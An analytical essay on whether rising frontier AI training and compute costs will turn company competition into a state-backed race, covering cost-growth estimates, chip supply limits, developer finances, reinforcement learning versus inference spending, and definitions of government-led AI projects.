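# Whether rising training costs will turn commercial AI racing into state-backed racing

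## What is the claim, and what would count as a state-backed race?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and private companies build nearly all of them. These companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and their spending on computing has been growing severalfold a year. A common forecast is that this spending will eventually exceed what private investors can pay. Under this forecast, only a few companies will remain, they will turn to governments for help, and the race among companies will become a race among states. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, described a split over who should pay if AI's needs keep growing. Some people think governments must coordinate the investment, and others think private companies can raise the money themselves.

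### Developers, compute and spending

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models with capabilities at or near the best available at the time. That standard moves whenever someone releases a better model, so lawmakers who wanted a fixed threshold have instead counted the calculations, or operations, used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the legal thresholds as 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. This processing power is called compute, and it is measured in operations or in numbers of chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 3, from 2025, at nearly twenty times that.

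A training run is the computation that produces a model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on its scores. Developers run many experiments before the "final run", which produces the model they release. Afterwards they use more compute for inference, which means running the trained model for customers, for research or to generate training data.

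"The cost of training a model" can mean quite different sums. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated it in several ways. Estimates based on cloud rental prices for chips were about twice as high, on average, as detailed estimates of the developer's own hourly costs. For four well-known models, the study also added up the cost of hardware, energy and research staff over the whole development, including experiments.

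The largest sums go on capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A developer can buy these itself or rent them from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that owns cloud data centers on the largest scale. If it rents, the hyperscaler bears the capex and the developer commits to years of payments. In November 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Anthropic's annual revenue, extrapolated from recent months, was $81 billion, and OpenAI's was roughly $70 billion. Each company's commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at the current rate, so both developers and the companies they rent from are counting on a great deal of growth.

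Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field in December 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. According to Parekh, OpenAI's best public model has the same score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on its own index, placed Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google. Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis. Since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

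### The argument in four steps

The forecast sounds like a single prediction, but it has four parts:

1. Costs keep rising faster than private means.
2. Fewer companies stay at the frontier.
3. The companies that remain turn to states for money or resources.
4. The states that pay gain control, and race each other.

Any one of these can turn out false while the others hold.

Whether costs outgrow private funding depends on how fast each grows and how far apart they start. Suppose staying at the frontier costs C this year, private sources would pay at most M, and C and M grow each year by factors of a and b. If M starts above C, costs catch up only if a is larger than b, and this takes ln(M/C) / ln(a/b) years. For example, if M starts at twenty times C and costs triple every year, they catch up in a little over seven years if M doubles every year, or a little over four if M grows by half every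 year.

The uncertain number is b. Korinek and Vipra (2024) cited an estimate that training costs for the most advanced models had grown 3.1-fold a year for fifteen years. Costs rising at that rate would outgrow the means of a company with normal growth, but the leading companies have grown much faster than that. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of means, because it also has to pay for inference and wages, and because investors will advance money against revenue that does not exist yet. No company can triple its sales every year for many years in an economy that grows by a few percent. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, an earlier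 essay, asked whether revenue would catch up before investors' capital ran out, and concluded that the public data were too thin for an answer.

The expectation that the field will thin out rests on fixed costs. A company pays for a training run once, whether it ends up with a thousand customers or a billion, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer and can best afford the next, larger run. Korinek and Vipra attributed much of the market's concentration to these fixed costs (compute above all, then skilled staff and large datasets). The field could thin out without any shortage of money, since two or three very rich companies might pay for everything themselves and never need a government. It could also stay crowded because followers catch up cheaply, even as the leaders strain to pay.

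A company that cannot afford a training run ten times larger than its last can train one twice as large, look for cheaper methods, or sell itself to a richer company. It turns to a government only if it insists on keeping its old pace and cannot get private funding, and the government must then agree to back it.

Even a developer with enough money might need a state's help to get a grid connection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. It suggested that the industry could probably find the money, but that power would be harder to secure because no existing industrial site draws so much. Companies might get around this by spreading a training run over several locations.

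A government that pays for AI training does not automatically control it, just as it can guarantee a student's loan without choosing the courses. Even with state control, a race requires at least two states that each treat the other's progress as a reason to spend more. The United States and China currently start far apart in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

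Because the forecast needs all four parts, someone can find each of them likely and still doubt the whole. At 70% for each, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 24%. (The 70% is an invented figure, for the arithmetic only.)

That 24% would be the chance of reaching a state-backed race by this route, and there are others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. His reasons were mostly espionage, military importance and the danger of leaving so much power with a company's chief executive. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. But according to Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also expected the big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions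 each, so his prediction does not require private money to run out.

A mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, lists four events that could push Washington toward tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised threshold in an area such as hacking or biology, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that advocates of government control usually cite safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth. Neither list includes a developer running short of cash.

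A government buying a stake in a developer or inspecting its models before release supports the cost argument only if the developer needed something that private sources would not supply.

### Support, backing and leadership

State support means purchases, permits, tax relief, loans or guarantees that leave decisions with the company. In a state-backed race, rival states pay for or direct the leading developers, and would keep them going when private investors would not, such as after a crash. This last condition matters most because governments buy software from nearly every large technology company, so a looser definition would count the race as state-backed from the start.

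Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of state control over a privately owned developer through contracts, rules, access rights or minority stakes. According to the Cairo Review essay, it is already under way in the United States.

For a government-led project there is a stricter test. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, needed a yes-or-no definition so that forecasters could attach probabilities to it (they averaged 34% for such a project building the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, if that AI comes from the United States by 2035). Under their test the government must do both of these things:

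- decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model;
- acquire the final model, and so decide how, or whether, to deploy it.

Formal authority over starting and stopping training is enough; officials don't have to choose the data or supervise the engineers. The company may keep a copy of the model, as long as the government can use its own copy as it sees fit.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe two arrangements that narrowly fail to qualify. In the first, the White House receives daily reports on a training run and can halt it, but never does, and the company deploys the model unhindered. This does not qualify because the government acquires nothing. In the second, the law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses, but officials have no part in the training. This does not qualify either, though a combination of the two could.

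Neither half of the test involves money. Anderson-Samways and Delaney distinguish five forms of government-led project: a consortium of several labs, a government lab, a voluntary contract with one company, nationalization midway through, and legal compulsion, where the state orders a private company to build the model. Berg and Ho do include spending in their definition of an "AI Manhattan Project". The US government initiates the project, private computing resources are pooled, and spending on compute reaches a share of the economy like that of the atomic bomb or Moon programmes at their peak. Their definition doesn't specify who ends up with the model.

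Three invented cases show how the definitions work.

**A lab with a large defence contract.** The defence ministry pays $5 billion a year, half of the lab's revenue, to use its models on classified networks. The lab decides what to train and when. This is state support whatever the amount, although such a large customer will have some influence and the arrangement could drift into soft nationalization. If the contract also gives the ministry a copy of each model to use as it likes, the lab meets the second half of the test but not the first. If instead the ministry commissions a particular model, can order the training to start or stop, and takes delivery at the end, it is a government-led project, even at a tenth of the price.

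A treasury that owns 5% of a lab does not have enough votes to start or stop a training run, or to take possession of the model. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definitions, the lab would count as a government lab only if an agency owned most of it, or if officials filled most of the seats on its board or in its management. The stake also doesn't show that the state has funded the lab. If the treasury buys newly issued shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, the lab receives about $50 billion. If the lab gives the shares away, it receives nothing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated an idea close to the second arrangement in 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*).

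A lab might borrow $50 billion for data centers with a treasury backstop, which is a promise to cover most of the lenders' loss if the lab stops paying. Lenders might then charge 6% instead of 9%, which would save the lab $1.5 billion a year and cost the treasury nothing as long as the lab pays. The treasury would have no say over training and get no model, so the lab would fail both halves of the test. I would still hesitate to call this mere support.

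A government guarantee of a lab's debt is worth most when private investors want to leave. If the lab defaults and the treasury pays the lenders and lets the lab close, the government has only provided costly support. If the treasury instead extends new guarantees to keep the lab level with a foreign rival, and the rival's government does the same, the two countries are in a state-backed race, even though no official in either country has made any decisions about a training run.

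### Who can stop

Whether the race becomes state-backed matters for the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. If engineers see worrying signs in a half-trained model, someone must be able to halt the run and absorb the losses from the delay, and who can do that may depend on who funds the training. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its competitors, and Aschenbrenner feared that competition could push all of them to race on. He imagined decision-makers weighing a three-month delay for safety against intelligence reports that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. He thought a government chain of command was better suited to that choice than a startup, though he was not confident that it would choose well. A state that sees a rival's lead as a national threat might also keep paying after private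 investors had given up, so a lack of money would no longer slow the race. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that forecasts could themselves help spark an arms race, if overconfident claims about an imminent American project lead other nations to launch their own.

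## How fast are the costs of frontier AI rising?

Most public figures for the cost of training a model come from Epoch AI. Developers disclose little about what they spend, so Epoch's researchers estimate the cost from the type and number of chips a developer used and how many hours the chips ran.

### Pricing a training run

A developer still owns its chips when a run ends, and charging the whole purchase to one model would exaggerate what that model cost. The researchers behind *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* therefore charged each run only for the value its chips lost during training. They took the loss from the pace of chip progress. Newer chips offer about 38% more computing per dollar each year, so a year-old chip is worth about 72% of its original price. The chip cost of a run is then roughly

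V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

where V is the value of one chip at the start of training (including its share of the server and the network), H is the number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, which compounds to the 28% drop. Electricity comes on top: chip-hours times the power each chip draws, with an allowance for cooling, times the local price. On average it made up 9% of the total.

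A developer that buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, everything included, pays $4 billion. If it starts a 90-day training run a year later, when each chip is worth about $29,000, the chips lose about $230 million of value during the run. Similarly, GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million by this method, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy.

The study's cloud-rental estimates are too high for developers that own their chips or have negotiated private deals. To estimate the cost of a model's whole development, the researchers assumed that all the computing, including failed attempts, comes to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. This raised GPT-4's hardware cost from under $40 million to $90 million. They estimated pay from lists of contributors and salary websites, and found that staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total for the four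 models they examined. These development estimates leave out the data center building and the purchase of training data, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### From 2.4 to 3.5 times a year

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied its basic method to 41 models that had ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grow at that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023, the most expensive training run will cost about $1 billion by the beginning of 2027. Its summary concluded that frontier training would become too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations.

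Epoch AI's current figure is higher: the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. Two other figures on the same page imply nearly the same rate. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and the compute a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. A developer that needs 5 times the compute at 1/1.49 of the price per unit would pay 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, times as much.

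The rates of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year cover different models and periods, so they don't show that cost growth has accelerated. The older rate covers frontier models of every kind back to 2016, while the fivefold growth in compute behind the newer one is for language models since 2020. The older rate also rose to about 3 when the researchers left out models trained on Google's own AI chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google doesn't sell them. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found a pace equal to 2.8 times a year for the largest models.

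The newer rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times, which would put cost growth between 2.7 and 4.0 times a year even if the figure for chip prices were exact. Computing per dollar also improves unevenly, and in a year when it doesn't improve, five times the compute costs five times as much. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

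Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. For a run that costs $1 billion today:

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $14 billion | $80 billion |
| 3.5 times | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion | $525 billion |

At Anthropic's current sales, $14 billion is about two months of revenue and $43 billion is more than six months. The five-year figures differ so much that the plausibility of the forecast's first step depends almost entirely on which growth rate is used.

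It isn't clear that any training run has cost $1 billion yet. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts the costliest known run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is growth of only about 2 times a year over the forty months since GPT-4, slower than either of Epoch AI's rates.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the database can only include models about which something is known. There seems to be no public cost estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of 2026, and one of them may well hold the true record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within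 the following two years. He would have known his own company's plans, but he may have counted costs that Epoch AI leaves out.

### A run, a year and a building

The bill for one training run is much smaller than a developer's yearly spending on compute, which also covers experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

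These growth rates overstate how fast the cost of staying at the frontier is rising, because much of the money is spent answering requests that customers pay for. The research firm Sacra calculates that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Compute spending therefore grew faster than revenue, but most of the increase was matched by new revenue.

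Some of the increase also came from paying extra to get compute quickly. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, quoted by Rijo in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), $5.0 billion of the quarter's costs, about half the total, went to compute under short-term commitments. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open.

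The long-term contracts account for most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, which Rijo writes are spread over the next two decades. If the payments were even, they would be about $45 billion a year, not far above Anthropic's current spending rate of almost $40 billion a year. But they are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic would find it hard to cancel a commitment for 2040 if its sales collapsed in 2028.

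Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a hypothetical American site that is owned by a hyperscaler, connected to the grid and filled with one type of Nvidia server. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment and a return for investors included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that it would be about $13 billion a year if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year under the model's assumptions about price and usage, so doubling the price of power would add little compared with the cost of chips.

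Published costs per gigawatt vary partly because some estimates count only the power for the servers, while others count the power for the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

If a developer used the entire one-gigawatt site for a two-month training run, the run would cost about a sixth of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost, or $1.4 billion. Someone would first have had to raise $38 billion to build the site. If the developer rents, the hyperscaler raises that money and then needs other tenants for the remaining years.

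The hardware for a leading AI cluster costs more than a training run, and its cost matters more to whether private money can keep up, but it has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that the cost of this hardware had grown by a factor of 1.9 each year. Training costs have risen faster partly because runs have been getting longer, and doubling the length of a run doubles its cost without requiring more chips.

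Even so, construction has outpaced some earlier expectations. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected from the trend in power use that AI supercomputers would need a gigawatt by 2029. By November 2026, the largest data centers were already approaching that level.

### What could slow the growth

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the supply of chips grows much more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

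Individual training runs have been able to grow faster than the supply of AI computing because each uses only a small share of it. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing while it lasts, and expected that installed total to grow 2.3 times a year. If runs grow 5 times a year without getting longer, each run's share will more than double annually, reaching a quarter of the total in about three years and exceeding all of it in under five. Growth has to slow before then, and probably well before, because a developer that wanted a quarter of the world's AI chips for one model would have to outbid nearly everyone else.

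Chip production could speed up instead. But spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a large enough acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

If the compute in a run could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips, its cost would rise by 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7 times a year. The $1 billion run would then cost less than $5 billion after three years, which several companies could pay out of current revenue. This assumes that chips keep getting cheaper, which a shortage makes less likely. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that developers will pay well above the usual price when capacity is scarce. A chip shortage could therefore limit the size of models more than it limits spending. It would also hamper a government, which would be competing for the same chips.

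It is uncertain whether supply growth is slowing further. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to a processor. High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

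Longer training runs have also contributed to growth, but they probably can't keep getting longer for much more time. Since 2020 the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year, and over a slightly longer period this increase supplied around a third of the growth in training compute. But a developer that trains for too long loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). The trend may have stalled already, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months.

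Once training runs stop getting longer, developers could expand their clusters fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which would strain chip supply more and require very large sums for hardware sooner. Or they could let training compute growth slow to 3.6-fold a year. The cost of a run would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's old estimate.

Epoch AI finds that a large American AI data center takes about 2.1 years to go from land clearing to one gigawatt of power. It dates the stages from satellite images, permits and company statements, and infers power partly from visible cooling equipment, a method that can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The figure is therefore approximate, but it means that most of the very large sites opening by the end of 2028 must be under construction now or start soon. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data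 center, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, or rent existing capacity at a premium. Neither adds to the world's total computing capacity, so a developer that received an extra $100 billion from investors or a government could take chips from its rivals next year but could not bring many new ones into operation before 2029.

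## How does the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference change who can pay?

A developer can add few chips on short notice, so it has to divide the ones it has among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. Only serving customers brings in money directly.

In pretraining, thousands of connected chips work on one job for weeks, and the model gets a correction for every word it predicts. Reinforcement learning gives far less feedback for the same amount of computing. One attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, can run to tens of thousands of words and end in a single score, and the developer needs many attempts at many tasks. Much of the computing therefore goes into running the model, as it would for a customer. Experiments include smaller versions of both kinds of training, generating practice data, and training models that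 the developer never releases.

Developers relied mostly on pretraining until about 2023. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. Since then, developers have applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

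No leading developer seems to have published how a current model's training compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the size of reinforcement learning's share is hard to say. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains in capability were coming from more reinforcement learning compute. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. The most direct comparison comes from Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, which disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the underlying model, as Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports. But a specialised coding model would be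 expected to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence about the share at Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI, replying to Ord, called the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and thought the method had probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

### The final run is a small part of research

We have better evidence on how much of a research compute budget goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) began with an earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Final runs for released models took roughly $500 million of that, or 9.6%. They then checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong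 stock exchange in January 2026.

The filings give the total for research but not the cost of final runs. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each published model had taken to train, and converted this into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, which is 989 trillion for the Nvidia chips they assumed in most cases. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which they assumed was roughly 15% to 35% for pretraining. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the estimate could vary. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research before the model comes out.

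Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the final runs of the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from others, so its true share is probably a little lower.

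The same formula shows why reinforcement learning is expensive. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $22 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At 5% utilisation, which is within both ranges Denain and Wu give for it, the same operations cost $112 million. If a developer split a model's operations equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would account for five-sixths of the cost.

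OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about ten times the compute used in its final training runs. The ratio was eight for Z.ai and more than four for MiniMax. All three are above the 1.2 to 4 times that the older cost study assumed for a single model, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because a company's research also serves future models. Research outside the final runs is easier to cut, since a developer short of money can drop its least promising experiments and still finish the model it plans to sell.

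### Customers pay for more than their own share

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and taking in $16.286 billion of revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute went to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

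A third of $8.945 billion is just under $3 billion, so each dollar of compute for customers brought in at least $5.40. That figure somewhat overstates how profitable the business is. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40% of revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. Some of the computing behind those sales may also be missing from Anthropic's bill. But even if serving customers cost twice as much, they would still pay $2.70 for every dollar of compute they used.

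The surplus pays for research. Anthropic's revenue was 1.8 times its whole compute bill, including research, which left $7.3 billion for staff and everything else. That was enough by one measure but not by another. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (Liu Jia 刘佳, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a net loss of about $8.7 billion, even excluding a much larger accounting charge.

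R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, above the ongoing research spending of Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer. Drug companies have also used sales of earlier products to pay for research that may fail, and for decades no state has had to take over the funding.

OpenAI was much further from breaking even in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Research compute alone made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of that year, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Investors have to cover such gaps, and the forecast's first step is a current concern for these companies.

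Serving paying users will probably take a larger share of compute. Liu cites internal forecasts that Anthropic would spend over $12 billion on training and nearly $7 billion on inference for paying users in 2026, then almost $23 billion and $16 billion in 2027. The share for serving would rise from about 37% to 41%. These forecasts date from early in the year and were far too low, since Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months, but the split may prove more accurate than the totals.

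Chips are also improving faster at running AI models than in raw speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

The shift to inference matters to the forecast mainly because it changes when the money comes in. A developer must pay for a whole training run before it has anything to sell. If it instead improves results by running a finished model longer on each question, customers who want better answers pay for the extra computation. Someone still has to build the data center first, but the developer doesn't have to bet on the success of one very large training run.

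This also changes the calculation that costs will outgrow private funding, which treated the two as independent. If a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on research, its research spending slows when sales do and can never outgrow its revenue. The developer would run into trouble only if it had to match a better-funded rival, or had promised to pay for chips that its customers no longer needed.

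### Moving a fifth of the chips

A developer can shift chips between research and serving, with some waste. Pretraining needs fast connections between chips, which serving mostly doesn't need, and SemiAnalysis notes that reinforcement learning's infrastructure needs are quite different from both. But since reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, its chips should be among the easiest to switch to serving customers.

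Chips can move between companies too. SpaceXAI built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to its rival Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes the deal, also reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May. Chips are better collateral than a half-trained model, which would be worth far less to a lender, because the lender can seize a failed developer's data center and find another tenant.

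Take an invented lab that rents all its chips for $10 billion a year. It uses $7 billion worth for research and $3 billion worth for customers, who pay $3 for every dollar of compute they use. Revenue is $9 billion. Staff and other costs add $3 billion, so the lab loses $4 billion a year, and its investors have just refused to cover the loss. It moves a fifth of its chips, worth $2 billion a year, from research to serving. What happens next depends on demand:

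| What the moved chips earn | Revenue | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per dollar of compute, as before | $15 billion | $13 billion | $2 billion profit |
| $1.50 per dollar of compute | $12 billion | $13 billion | $1 billion loss |
| Nothing, because no customers are waiting | $9 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion loss |

If the lab can fill the extra capacity only by cutting prices for everyone, it breaks even at $2.60 per dollar of compute, a cut of 13%. Research spending falls from $7 billion to $5 billion. If final runs take a tenth of the original research budget, the lab can fund them in full and cut the rest of its research by about a third. It would still have a new model to sell next year, but the model would probably be worse than its rivals', and customers might leave.

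The top row looks most realistic in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. In a slump, the bottom row would be more realistic. Many labs would move chips to serving at the same time and prices would fall. A lender who seized a data center would need a tenant in the same weak market, so the chips would be worth least as collateral when lenders were most likely to need it.

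The example also shows that the lab carries the risk. Its bill stays at $13 billion in every row because it has promised to pay for the chips however they are used. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, makes the same point about Anthropic, whose customers can leave at any time while its commitments remain. Moving chips to serving helps a lab that has too little money for research much more than one that has too few customers.

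### Research without a ceiling

The opposite case starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can use more and more compute. Good text for pretraining is limited, but a developer can always create more tasks and have the model attempt each one more often. The developer cannot simply shift this work to inference, which customers pay for, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things it could not do before, no matter how long it worked on a question, as Epoch AI argued in its reply to Ord.

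AI that does research may want even more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes a lab's researchers four times as productive but compute stays the same, progress becomes only 2.1 times as fast, because the lab lacks the compute to test all their ideas. If compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a lab would therefore expand its research compute in proportion to the help it gets from AI. The research organisation METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the extra compute. On this view, better AI makes each research chip more valuable, so a lab's demand for chips grows with every model it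 builds.

Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took only about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share is unlikely to stay small, since Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI.

A lab with unlimited uses for compute still has a limited budget. Tadepalli's proportional rule assumes that the price of additional compute stays level, but in a shortage it rises. A lab that can't get more chips must divert some from serving customers. At Anthropic's first-half average, each dollar of compute diverted would give up more than $5 of revenue, which is a strong reason for a lab to limit how much it diverts.

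This restraint disappears for a model that the developer keeps to itself, whether out of caution or to stay ahead of rivals. Such a model can earn money only indirectly, by making the next product better or cheaper to run, and until then the developer depends on sales of weaker models. Those sales can last a while if rivals hold back too, but they can shrink within months if one of them releases something better. A government that wanted the model for its own use would then be an obvious alternative source of money.

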